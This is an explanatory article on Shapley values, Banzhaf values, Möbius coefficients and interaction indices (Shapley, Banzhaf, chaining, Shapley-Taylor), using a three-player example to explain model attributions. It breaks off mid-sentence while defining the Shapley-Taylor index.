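# Shapley interaction indices, the Möbius representation of cooperative games, and the dominance of low-order interactions

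## Cooperative games, coalitions and the Shapley value

A cooperative game assigns a number to every subset of a set of players. The players may be firms sharing a cost, voters on a council or, in machine learning, the words of a sentence that a model classifies. The Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, divides the number assigned to the whole set among the individual players. It does not show separately which effects arise only when players act together. The Möbius representation writes a game as a sum of effects, one for each group of players, and Shapley interaction indices condense those effects into scores for groups up to a chosen size. Researchers applying these tools to trained models have often found that the effects of single players, pairs and other small groups largely determine the numbers a game assigns, though not in every game.

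### Players, coalitions and the value function

Let N be a set of n players. A coalition is any subset S of N, including the empty set ∅ and the full set N, called the grand coalition. The value function v assigns a number v(S), the worth of S, to each of the 2^n coalitions. Many authors also require v(∅) = 0. Subtracting v(∅) from every worth makes any game meet this condition without changing the differences in worth between coalitions.

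A game with three players, A, B and C, will serve as the running example. Its numbers are arbitrary.

| Coalition | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth v | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

A alone is worth 4 and B alone is worth 2, but together they are worth 10, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate values. C alone is worth 0 and adds nothing to A, but adding it to B raises the value from 2 to 5.

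A trained model does not come with such a table, but we can build one by masking. A sentiment classifier, for example, scores a whole sentence and has no built-in output for a subset of its words. Suppose a classifier f gives high scores to favourable reviews, and we want to analyse its score for "The film is not bad". The sentence's five words are the players, so there are 32 coalitions. To find v({not, bad}), we keep those two words in place, replace each of the other three with a neutral placeholder, and record the classifier's score. Repeating this for all 32 coalitions defines the game for this classifier and sentence. A good classifier should score "bad" alone low and "not bad" much higher, so the effect of adding "not" depends on whether "bad" is already there.

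Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, a software package for computing such quantities, built this kind of game from film-review excerpts of up to 14 words. They replaced missing words with the language model's mask token and evaluated all 16,384 coalitions of each 14-word excerpt. The same method works for images, with patches as players, and for models that take both images and text. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), the players are the tokens (small units of input) of an image and of a question about it, and an attention mask hides the absent ones from the model. The value function measures how far the tokens present shift the model toward its language prior (the answer it favours from the wording alone), not whether the answer is right.

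The players can also be training examples instead of inputs, with v(S) the loss of a model trained only on the examples in S. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods can each be specified by three independent choices: how to remove players, which output to record, and how to summarise the resulting game. The first two choices determine v, and game theory proper concerns only the third.

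### Ways of filling in what is absent

There are three main rules for the removal step. Here x is the input under study, and x_S is the part of it that belongs to the coalition S.

- With a fixed baseline, v(S) = f(x_S, r), where r holds reference values for the absent inputs. Zeros, grey pixels, feature averages and the mask token are all common.
- With marginal averaging, v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest), where the absent inputs X_rest come from the data without regard to x_S.
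- With conditional averaging, v(S) is the average of f over only those cases that agree with x on S.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a further option, which fills in the removed features using a causal model of how the features depend on one another. Covert and colleagues list many others, including blurring part of an image, sampling a replacement from a generative model and retraining a separate model for every subset. They consider blurring only an approximate removal, because a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible and the output still depends on the supposedly removed pixels.

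### The Shapley value

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In the running example, A contributes 4 to the empty coalition but 8 to {B}, so A's overall contribution is undefined until we choose how to average these values. Shapley averaged a player's marginal contributions over every order in which the players can arrive one at a time. With three players there are six orders.

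| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 5.67 | 5.17 | 1.17 |

Each row sums to 12, the worth of ABC, so the averages do too (before rounding, they are 34/6, 31/6 and 7/6). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this average as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

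One can skip the orders and sum over coalitions directly:

φ_i(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For three players, it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member, and 1/3 when S contains both other players. For A this gives 4/3 + 8/6 + 4/6 + 7/3 = 5.67, as before. In general, the weights for each coalition size add up to 1/n and are equal for all coalitions of that size.

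### The four axioms and what they settle

The case for this particular average rests on four properties.

Efficiency means that the players' values add up to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry means that two players receive the same value if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. The dummy property means that a player whose marginal contribution is always zero receives zero. C in the running example is worth nothing alone but is not a dummy, because it adds 3 to B and 2 to AB. Linearity means that the values for a sum of two games are the sums of their values, and that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its values by the same constant. Linearity is useful in masking because the Shapley values of a game that averages over many baselines drawn from the data are the averages of the values for the separate baselines.

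The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* prove this with unanimity games, which are worth 1 when every member of a given group T is present and 0 otherwise. If such a game is multiplied by a constant c, players outside T are dummies and receive nothing, while players in T are interchangeable and receive equal amounts. Efficiency makes these amounts add up to c, so each member of T receives c/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity determines what each player receives in any game. A player's Shapley value is therefore the sum of its equal shares of the weights of the groups it belongs to.

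Several sets of axioms characterize the Shapley value. Shapley originally used three, combining the dummy property with efficiency (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, showed that linearity is unnecessary if efficiency and symmetry are joined by the condition that a player's value depend only on its own marginal contributions. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms need only be imposed on the games that can be built from the subgames of a single game v, rather than on all games. This result is relevant to explaining a single prediction, where only one game is of interest.

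The Shapley axioms do not determine the choice of v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate this with a model f(x, y) = y², which ignores x. In their data, x and y both equal 5 in one very rare case; otherwise x is always 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often. Conditional averaging sets v(S) to the average output given the values of the features in S. For the rare case, v(∅) is about 2.5. Knowing that x = 5 is enough to identify the case, so v({x}) = 25, and v({y}) and v({x, y}) are also 25. The gain of 22.5 is split evenly, so x receives 11.25 even though the model never uses it. The axioms still hold because x, although a dummy in f, is not a dummy in v.

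The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of the ten features have no influence on the output, yet conditional averaging gave those seven non-zero values. Continuous features make the problem worse. If no training example shares any feature value with the patient in question, conditioning on any one feature singles out that patient, so the first feature added in each ordering receives the whole gain. Averaging over orderings then gives all ten features identical scores.

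A fixed baseline avoids both problems, but it has to be chosen. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a baseline of all zeros can produce odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary, as in the coding of a person's gender. If the baseline is the average, a person of average height and weight receives zero for both features. Covert and colleagues instead favor conditional averaging. They argue that it is the only removal rule consistent with the ordinary axioms of probability, and that it gives the scores a meaning in terms of information.

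Much of this disagreement seems to come from people asking different questions. Someone auditing a loan model for use of a protected attribute wants to know what the formula does, and conditional averaging can wrongly suggest that the model uses it. Someone asking how much an input reveals about the prediction has good reason to credit a correlated feature that the formula leaves out. Either way, the fill-in rule is part of the game's definition, and it changes the interactions between players as well as their individual scores.

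### The Banzhaf value

Giving every coalition the same weight, instead of every coalition size, produces the Banzhaf value:

β_i(v) = (1 / 2^(n−1)) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

A's marginal contributions to ∅, B, C and BC are 4, 8, 4 and 7, so its Banzhaf value is 23/4 = 5.75. B gets 5.25 and C gets 1.25. Equivalently, a player's Banzhaf value is the mean worth of the coalitions that contain the player minus the mean worth of those that do not. For A, this is 7.5 − 1.75 = 5.75.

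The three values add up to 12.25, not 12, because the Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, dummy and linearity but not efficiency. Instead, when two players merge into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent, the new player's Banzhaf value is the sum of theirs. If A and B merge, the new player's Banzhaf value is 5.75 + 5.25 = 11. Its Shapley value is also 11, but the separate Shapley values of A and B add up to only 10.83.

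The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where it counts the ways a voter can swing the outcome (Dubey and Shapley, 1979, *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*). The corresponding Shapley index counts the orders of support in which the voter is pivotal. With three players, the two values hardly differ. With 14, the Shapley value gives the contribution to an empty coalition a weight of 1/14 and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/8,192, so the Banzhaf value describes almost entirely what a player does when about half the others are present. Researchers who explain predictions mostly prefer the Shapley value because it satisfies the efficiency axiom.

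### The cost of a full table

Unless v has some known structure, computing either value requires the worth of all 2^n coalitions. The number of orders, n!, grows faster than 2^n, but every order uses the same 2^n worths. Evaluating those worths is the bottleneck, since each takes at least one run of the model. Three players need 8 runs and 16 players need 65,536, the largest size at which Muschalik and colleagues tabulated games in full. Thirty players need more than a billion runs, or about twelve days at a millisecond per run. A 60-word paragraph, with each word as a player, needs about 10^18.

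Known structure in a game can make its exact Shapley values feasible to compute. For decision trees, an algorithm that follows the branches computes them in polynomial time. Otherwise, one evaluates a sample of coalitions, whose size is called the budget, and estimates the Shapley values from it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators at a budget of roughly 100 evaluations per player. For its largest game, with 101 players, the budget was 11,126 of about 10^30 coalitions.

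### Equal values, opposite games

Even an exact Shapley value can be identical for games that have little in common. Here are two, each with players P and Q.

| Game | v(∅) | v(P) | v(Q) | v(PQ) | Shapley value of P | Shapley value of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Substitutes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, neither player achieves anything without the other. Latitude and longitude come close to this in a model of house prices, an example Muschalik and colleagues use, because only the two together give a location. In the second game, either player alone achieves the full value and the other adds nothing, like two words in a review that make the same point. Each player's Shapley value and Banzhaf value are 1 in both games, but the pair effect, v(PQ) − v(P) − v(Q) + v(∅), is +2 for the complements (synergy) and −2 for the substitutes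 (redundancy).

Fumagalli and colleagues give the general reason. Any game is the sum of an odd part, whose worth changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an even part, whose worth stays the same. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part. Subtracting the complements game from the substitutes game gives worths of 0, 2, 2 and 0, the same for every coalition as for its complement. This difference is wholly even, so the two games have the same Shapley value.

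With a third player in the game, a pair effect can depend on whether that player is present. In the running example, A and B together exceed the sum of their separate contributions by 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 when C is absent and by 12 − 4 − 5 + 0 = 3 when C is present.

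## Writing a game as a sum of group effects with the Möbius transform

The Möbius transform removes this dependence on context by measuring each group's effect with all other players absent. The joint effect of A and B is then 4, and the drop from 4 to 3 when C joins counts as an effect of all three players together. Each group S has one Möbius coefficient, a(S), and the worth of a coalition is the sum of the coefficients of all the groups inside it.

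### From worths to coefficients

We can find the coefficients by starting with the smallest groups. The empty group gets a(∅) = v(∅), which is 0 in the running example. Each larger group's coefficient is its worth minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the two-player case. If the worths of ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are α, β, γ and δ, the coefficients are α, β − α, γ − α and δ − β − γ + α. The last expression is the pair effect that separated the complements from the substitutes. We calculate the coefficients for the running example as follows.

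| Group | Worth v | Coefficients of the smaller groups inside it | Coefficient a |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | none | 4 |
| B | 2 | none | 2 |
| C | 0 | none | 0 |
| AB | 10 | 4 + 2 | 4 |
| AC | 4 | 4 + 0 | 0 |
| BC | 5 | 2 + 0 | 3 |
| ABC | 12 | 4 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 3 | −1 |

Adding up the last column gives 4 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 3 − 1 = 12, the worth of ABC. For the worth of BC we add only the coefficients of B, C and BC, which gives 5.

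There is also a direct route from the worths to any one coefficient. To find a(ABC), start with v(ABC) = 12 and subtract the worths of the three pairs, 10 + 4 + 5 = 19. This removes every pair coefficient once, as it should. But each single-player coefficient sits in two of the pairs and only once in v(ABC), so we have now subtracted it once too often. Adding back the three single worths, 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, repairs this and leaves 12 − 19 + 6 = −1. (If v(∅) were not zero, we would subtract it at the end.) Alternately subtracting too much and adding some back is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. For a group of any size it gives the Möbius transform, and the sum over groups is its inverse:

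a(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

v(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} a(S)

We can check the first formula by replacing each v(T) with the sum of the coefficients that make it up. If a group R lacks m of the players in S, its coefficient a(R) appears once for every coalition T that contains R and is contained in S, with signs that add up to (1 − 1)^m. This sum is 0 when m > 0 and 1 when m = 0, so only a(S) remains.

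Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, treated inclusion-exclusion as the simplest case of the general problem of recovering the terms of a sum over an ordered set. If the set is the whole numbers in their usual order, the sum is a running total, and we recover its terms by subtracting neighbouring totals. If we order the positive whole numbers by divisibility instead, we get the formula that Möbius derived in 1832, which gives the transform its name. For coalitions ordered by inclusion, v corresponds to the running total and a to the differences. Rota credited the first coherent version of the inversion formula to Weisner and the fully general statement to Ward.

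The comparison with differences also covers groups that join a coalition that already has members. The discrete derivative of S at a coalition T, written Δ_S v(T), is the joint effect of adding S to T beyond the effects of S's smaller subgroups. Muschalik and colleagues write it as the same alternating sum, with T present throughout:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(T ∪ L)

The coefficient a(S) is the discrete derivative of S at the empty coalition. The derivative at any other coalition T is the sum of the coefficients of S joined with each subset of T. For A and B in the presence of C, this is a(AB) + a(ABC) = 4 − 1 = 3, as before. The triple coefficient of −1 is the change in the pair effect of A and B when C joins, and the same holds for the other two pairs when the remaining player joins.

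### Unanimity games and why the coefficients are unique

The inverse formula amounts to v = Σ a(T) u_T, where u_T is the unanimity game of group T, worth 1 only when all of T is present. The Möbius coefficients are therefore the weights that write v as a sum of unanimity games. If we let x_A be 1 when A is present and 0 when A is absent, and likewise for the others, u_T is the product of its members' variables and the game becomes a polynomial. The running example is

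v = 4x_A + 2x_B + 4x_A x_B + 3x_B x_C − x_A x_B x_C.

Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* proves that these weights are unique for games with v(∅) = 0. Suppose that some weighted sum of unanimity games is worth 0 for every coalition, although not all the weights are 0. Let T₀ be a smallest group with a non-zero weight. Only groups inside T₀ contribute to its worth, and all of them except T₀ have weight 0. The worth of T₀ therefore equals its own non-zero weight, which is a contradiction. So the unanimity games are linearly independent. There are 2^n − 1 of them, and a game is specified by the worths of its 2^n − 1 non-empty coalitions, so the unanimity games form a basis and each game has exactly one set of weights.

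The transform therefore neither loses nor adds information. A table of worths lists a game's coordinates in the basis of games that are worth 1 for a single coalition and 0 for all others. *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025) describes the Möbius transform as a change between that basis and the unanimity games. The coefficients are unique only once we have chosen unanimity games as the building blocks. With other building blocks, the same game has different coefficients and may look simpler or more complicated.

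Shapley noted this expansion in 1953 and used it to prove that his value is unique. Game theorists call the coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after Harsanyi's *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). The name fits because a(S) is the surplus left in S after subtracting the dividends of every smaller group inside it.

### The Shapley value as an equal split

The axioms force each unanimity game to pay its members equally, and the orders of arrival show the mechanism. In a given order, u_S jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of S arrives, so that player collects the whole coefficient a(S). Each member of S is the last to arrive in the same share of all orders, 1/|S|. Averaging over orders therefore gives each member a(S)/|S|, and adding up over groups gives

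φ_i(v) = Σ_{S ∋ i} a(S) / |S|.

A's value is 4 + 4/2 + 0/2 − 1/3 = 5.67, which matches the average over the six orders. B gets 2 + 4/2 + 3/2 − 1/3 = 5.17 and C gets 0 + 0/2 + 3/2 − 1/3 = 1.17.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula alongside the matching one for the Banzhaf value, where each member of S receives a(S)/2^(|S|−1). Similarly, when i joins a coalition drawn at random from the other players, i receives a(S) only if the other |S| − 1 members are already there, which has probability 1/2^(|S|−1). The formula also explains why the Banzhaf values in the running example added up to 12.25. The two members of a pair each receive half its coefficient, which adds up to the whole, but the three members of a triple each receive only a quarter. Together they receive three quarters of the −1, so the total is 0.25 too high. In a group of ten, the members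 together receive about 2% of the coefficient.

The equal split loses the sizes of the groups that contributed to a player's score. The complements game from the previous section has a single non-zero coefficient, 2 for the pair PQ. The substitutes game has coefficients of 2 for P, 2 for Q and −2 for the pair. The equal split gives each player 1 in both games.

### Each coefficient as a logical AND

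A unanimity game is a logical AND of its members' presence. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, interpret the Möbius coefficients of neural networks in this way. In their example, a network recognises a dog's face from three image regions, and the coefficient of the three regions counts towards the output only when all three are visible. For a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, with the parts of a motorbike as players, they report that the light and front wheel together usually had a positive effect, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually had a negative one.

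Kang and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier applied to the review "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a strongly positive one because the classifier has picked up the double negative. All the coefficients add up to the sentence's score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes the 32 groups that contain it from the sum and leaves the other 32 unchanged. The score falls to −0.96, so the coefficients of the removed groups add up to 1.94.

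Any game can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs, even one whose worths are random numbers, because this follows from the algebra alone. Writing a network's output this way is therefore not by itself evidence that the network reasons with ANDs. Measuring the coefficients and finding that a few account for nearly all of the output could provide such evidence.

### An OR needs every subset

Some simple games cannot be written as a short sum of ANDs. One is the logical OR of k players, which is worth 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. For example, a review might contain several phrases that each reveal its verdict. The game's worth is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − x_i), since that product is 1 only when every player is absent. Multiplying out gives a coefficient for every non-empty group of the k players, which is +1 if the group has an odd number of members and −1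 if it has an even number. With three players, the seven coefficients are +1 for each player, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. With ten players, there are 1,023 coefficients, all of magnitude 1.

Leaving out the larger groups approximates the game poorly. With all ten players present, the true worth is 1, but the single-player coefficients add up to 10, those for singles and pairs to 10 − 45 = −35, and those for singles, pairs and triples to 85. This is a serious limitation because redundancy between inputs is common in text and images, and some researchers who study neural networks allow OR effects alongside the ANDs.

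Coefficients can also be much larger than any worth in the game. In a council of ten where any six votes carry a motion, every coalition is worth 0 or 1, yet the full council's coefficient is 126. *Exact bounds of the Möbius inverse of monotone set functions* (2015) studies how large coefficients can be in games like this one, where worth never falls when a player joins. A simple threshold can therefore produce a large high-order coefficient, most of which is cancelled by other large coefficients of the opposite sign.

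### k-additive games

A game is k-additive if the coefficients of all groups with more than k members are zero. Michel Grabisch introduced the idea in 1997 in work on capacities, which are games where worth never falls as players join. Decision theorists use capacities to weigh several criteria together. A 1-additive game is additive in the ordinary sense, so each coalition is worth the sum of its members' separate worths. *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities* (Miranda Menéndez, Grabisch and Gil, 2005) describes how k-additive capacities range from probability measures at k = 1 to capacities of any kind at k = n. The running example is 3-additive because a(ABC) is not zero.

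A k-additive game with n players has one free parameter for each non-empty group of up to k players, for a total of C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,k), where C(n,l) is the number of groups of l players. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) notes that for fixed k, this total grows only as fast as n^k.

| Players | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
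| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 60 | 60 | 1,830 | 36,050 | about 10^18 |

Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, used this reduction to approximate the Shapley values of a model's predictions with fewer evaluations. They argue that 2-additive models, with n(n + 1)/2 parameters, have proved flexible enough in decision-making applications. They define a k-additive game as one whose Shapley interaction indices (averages of discrete derivatives), rather than Möbius coefficients, are zero above order k. The two definitions are equivalent because the index of a group is a weighted sum of the coefficients of that group and of the larger groups containing it.

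In an exactly k-additive game, the worths of coalitions with at most k players determine all the others. Using this as a shortcut for real models is risky because small higher-order coefficients can add up to a large error. If we treat the running example as 2-additive and measure only singles and pairs, we predict 13 for ABC instead of 12. That error comes from one triple, and larger games have many more. With 20 players, a coefficient of −0.01 for each of the 1,140 triples would put the prediction for the full input off by 11.4, because the full input includes every triple.

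### Computing all the coefficients at once

Applying the formula for a(S) separately to each group takes 3^n terms in total, since each player can be outside S, in S but not in T, or in both. A faster method starts with the table of worths and handles one player at a time. For player A, it takes the entry of each coalition that contains A and subtracts the current entry of the same coalition without A. It then does the same for B on the updated table, and so on for the remaining players.

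| | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worths | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| After A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| After B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| After C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

After the step for A, the entries for coalitions that contain A are A's marginal contributions, 4, 8, 4 and 7. After the step for B, the entries for AB and ABC are the pair effects of A and B without C (4) and with C (3). The last row holds the Möbius coefficients. The players can be processed in any order, and adding instead of subtracting turns the coefficients back into worths. The method works because each player is in or out of a coalition independently of the others, so the alternating sum factors into one difference per player. Rota proved the sign rule for subsets in the same way, by treating the set of all subsets as a product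 of n two-element chains.

Each player requires 2^(n−1) subtractions, so the transform takes n·2^(n−1) in total. For 20 players that is about 10.5 million, against 3.5 billion terms for the direct formula. A laptop can do this quickly, and Kang and colleagues computed full transforms for models with about 20 features. Filling in the first row is still the slowest step, and their algorithm avoids the full table when only a few coefficients are non-zero.

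### How noise turns into high-order structure

The worths are often inexact, although we have treated them as exact so far. If the players are training examples, the loss of the retrained model varies with the random seed. If a language model samples its answers, its score varies from one run to the next. Averaging over baselines also adds error if we draw new baselines for each coalition.

Suppose that every worth has an independent error with variance σ². The coefficient a(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| worths. Variances of independent errors add whether we add or subtract the terms, so the error in a(S) has variance 2^|S| σ². Its standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of √2 with every extra player in the group. If σ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.02 for a pair, 0.32 for a group of ten and more than 10 for a group of twenty.

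The number of groups of a given size also grows with the size, up to half the number of players, so most of the error is at high orders. The expected sum of the squared errors over all coefficients is 3^n σ², and the share from groups of size s is the probability of getting s heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads two times in three. For 20 players, the largest shares come from groups of 13 and 14, and groups of up to three players contribute about three millionths of the total. A game with no interactions, measured with a little noise, would therefore seem to consist mostly of interactions among a dozen or more players.

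Any rule for choosing the important coefficients must account for this. Ren and colleagues count a coefficient as salient if its size exceeds 5% of the largest one. If the largest is 1 and the worths have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, more than a third of five-player groups with no real effect would pass. Their networks give the same output every time, so they don't have this kind of random error. But a fixed network can still respond a little erratically to odd-looking masked inputs, and if these irregularities are unrelated across coalitions, they add up in the same way. The resulting coefficients would be exact but would not describe a meaningful pattern.

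Errors that the coalitions share distort the coefficients much less than errors that differ between coalitions. For example, adding the same constant to every worth changes only a(∅). If we average over baselines and use the same draws for every coalition, the averaged table is itself an exact game, and its coefficients are the averages of the coefficients for the separate baselines.

Summing the noisy coefficients of a coalition's subsets still gives its measured worth exactly, because the errors from the other measurements cancel. Averages over many coalitions are much less noisy than single coefficients. In the three-player game, independent errors give a(ABC) a variance of 8σ², while each player's Shapley value, computed from the same eight worths, has a variance of about 0.56σ².

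## Interaction indices and how they share out higher-order effects

A game with 30 players has over a billion Möbius coefficients, and each one measures a group with all other players absent. But someone who asks whether two words in a sentence reinforce each other usually wants to know how they interact within the whole sentence, not with the other words replaced by placeholders. An interaction index gives each group a single score that takes the other players into account. The indices differ mainly in how they distribute the effects of large groups among the smaller groups inside them.

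### Averaging the discrete derivative

Interaction indices average the discrete derivative Δ_S v(T), the joint effect of S in the presence of T. We can build it up one player at a time:

Δ_{S∪{i}} v(T) = Δ_S v(T ∪ {i}) − Δ_S v(T)

For a pair, the discrete derivative is the change in one player's marginal contribution when the other joins. For three players, it is the change in the interaction between two of them when the third joins. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, point out that a derivative of zero for three players rules out only a simultaneous interaction among all three. Two of them may still interact strongly, as long as the third doesn't change that interaction.

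In a game with n players a pair has 2^(n−2) derivatives, such as the 4 and 3 of AB in the running example, so an index needs a rule for weighting them. Guillermo Owen proposed one for pairs in 1972, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to groups of any size. This is the Shapley interaction index:

I_Sh(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} [ |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T)

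The weights treat every size of T alike, as in the Shapley value, and for a single player the formula is the Shapley value. The Banzhaf interaction index treats every coalition T alike instead:

I_Bz(S) = (1 / 2^(n−|S|)) Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T)

With three players, a pair can join only two coalitions, and both indices give each coalition a weight of one half. The scores are (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 for AB, (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 for AC and (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 for BC.

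Both indices are simpler in terms of Möbius coefficients:

I_Sh(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

I_Bz(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T) / 2^(|T|−|S|)

The Shapley weights come from treating the members of S as a single player and letting all players arrive in random order. The index is the average derivative of S at the set of players who arrive before this merged player. The coefficient a(T) enters the derivative only if the other |T| − |S| members of T arrive before the merged player, which has probability 1/(|T| − |S| + 1). For the Banzhaf index, each of those members is present independently with probability 1/2. A group of ten therefore contributes 1/9 of its coefficient to each pair inside it under the Shapley index, but only 1/256 under the Banzhaf index. In the running example, AC has a coefficient of 0 but a score of −0.5, which is half of the triple's −1.

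### The axioms behind the two indices

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived both indices by adding one axiom at a time. Linearity makes a group's score a weighted sum of coalition worths. Their dummy axiom requires that a player who adds exactly its own worth to every coalition it joins have no interaction with any group.

These two axioms imply that the score is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. For the pair ij, take the unanimity game of everyone except i. Player i is a dummy in that game, so the pair must score 0. Only N and N without i have non-zero worth, so their weights must cancel. Repeating the argument with smaller unanimity games shows that the worths enter in blocks of four with the signs +, −, −, +, as in a pair's derivative. Symmetry between players then makes the weights depend only on the sizes of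 the groups.

Grabisch and Roubens fix the weights with a recursive axiom. The interaction of a group S must equal the interaction of S without j when j is always present, minus the same quantity when j is always absent. In the running example, take S = AB and j = B. With B always present, A adds 8 when it comes before C and 7 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 7.5. With B absent, A's Shapley value is 4, so the interaction of AB is 3.5. Repeating this step reduces the interaction of any group to values of single players. The result is the Shapley interaction index if those are Shapley values, and the Banzhaf interaction index if they are Banzhaf values.

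For pairs, the index has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. If A and B merge into one player, that player's Shapley value is 11. Subtracting A's Shapley value in the game without B (4) and B's in the game without A (3.5) again gives 3.5, the gain from working as a unit.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with one about partnerships, which are groups whose members have no effect on any coalition until all of them are present. Such a group behaves like a single player, so they require its interaction score to equal the value it would have if merged into one player. In the unanimity game of T, every group S inside T is a partnership. Merging S leaves a unanimity game with |T| − |S| + 1 players, each with a Shapley value of 1/(|T| − |S| + 1), which is the weight in the Möbius form above. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional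 Decomposition* (2024) explains that this axiom and the others together yield the Shapley index if the single-player scores are efficient, and the Banzhaf index if a merged pair's value is the sum of its members' values.

Both indices belong to a family, characterized by Fujimoto and colleagues, in which the weights on a group's derivatives are non-negative, add up to 1 and depend only on sizes. The Möbius coefficient is a member, with all its weight on the empty coalition. The chaining index, from Marichal and Roubens's *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, is another, and it gives S a share |S|/|T| of a(T). It also reduces to the Shapley value for single players but scores AB at 4 − 2/3 = 3.33, so the Shapley value alone does not determine how to score pairs.

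Suppose each player outside S is present with probability x, independently of the others. Every index in the family is an average of the expected derivative of S over some distribution of x. Each coefficient a(T) with T ⊇ S contributes a(T)·x^(|T|−|S|) to that expected derivative. The Shapley index spreads x evenly between 0 and 1, the Banzhaf index fixes it at 1/2, and the Möbius coefficient fixes it at 0.

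### Why the scores do not add up to the worth

The Shapley values of the single players already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the total over all groups equals that amount only if the scores of the larger groups sum to zero. In the running example, the singles add up to 12 and the pairs add another 5.5, for a total of 17.5. The index counts the same effect again at each level. A triple's coefficient is counted as three thirds among the singles, three halves among the pairs and once for the triple itself, or 3.5 times in total.

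Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that an explanation of a prediction should divide up the prediction, which the Shapley interaction index does not do. In a game worth 1 only when all n players are present, it gives each pair 1/(n − 1), so the pairs alone add up to n/2. They also consider majority voting, where with three voters every pair scores 0 and the triple scores −2. As the number of voters grows, the sum of the scores over all groups keeps changing sign and its absolute value grows without limit, even though the full electorate is always worth 1.

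The zero for pairs is less strange than they suggest, because two voters complement each other when the third is absent (+1) and are redundant when the third is present (−1), so their average interaction is zero. The objection to the growing totals is stronger, because those totals can't be read as shares.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues make their index depend on a top order k, the size of the largest groups in the explanation. The scores of all non-empty groups with up to k members must add up to v(N) − v(∅). This form of efficiency, together with linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, determines a unique index only for k = 1, so they add an axiom called interaction distribution. It requires that, in the unanimity game of T, any group with fewer members than T and fewer than k scores 0. This is meant to keep the effects of large groups out of the scores of small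 ones.

The result is the Shapley-Taylor index. Groups below the top order keep their Möbius coefficients, and groups at the top order receive

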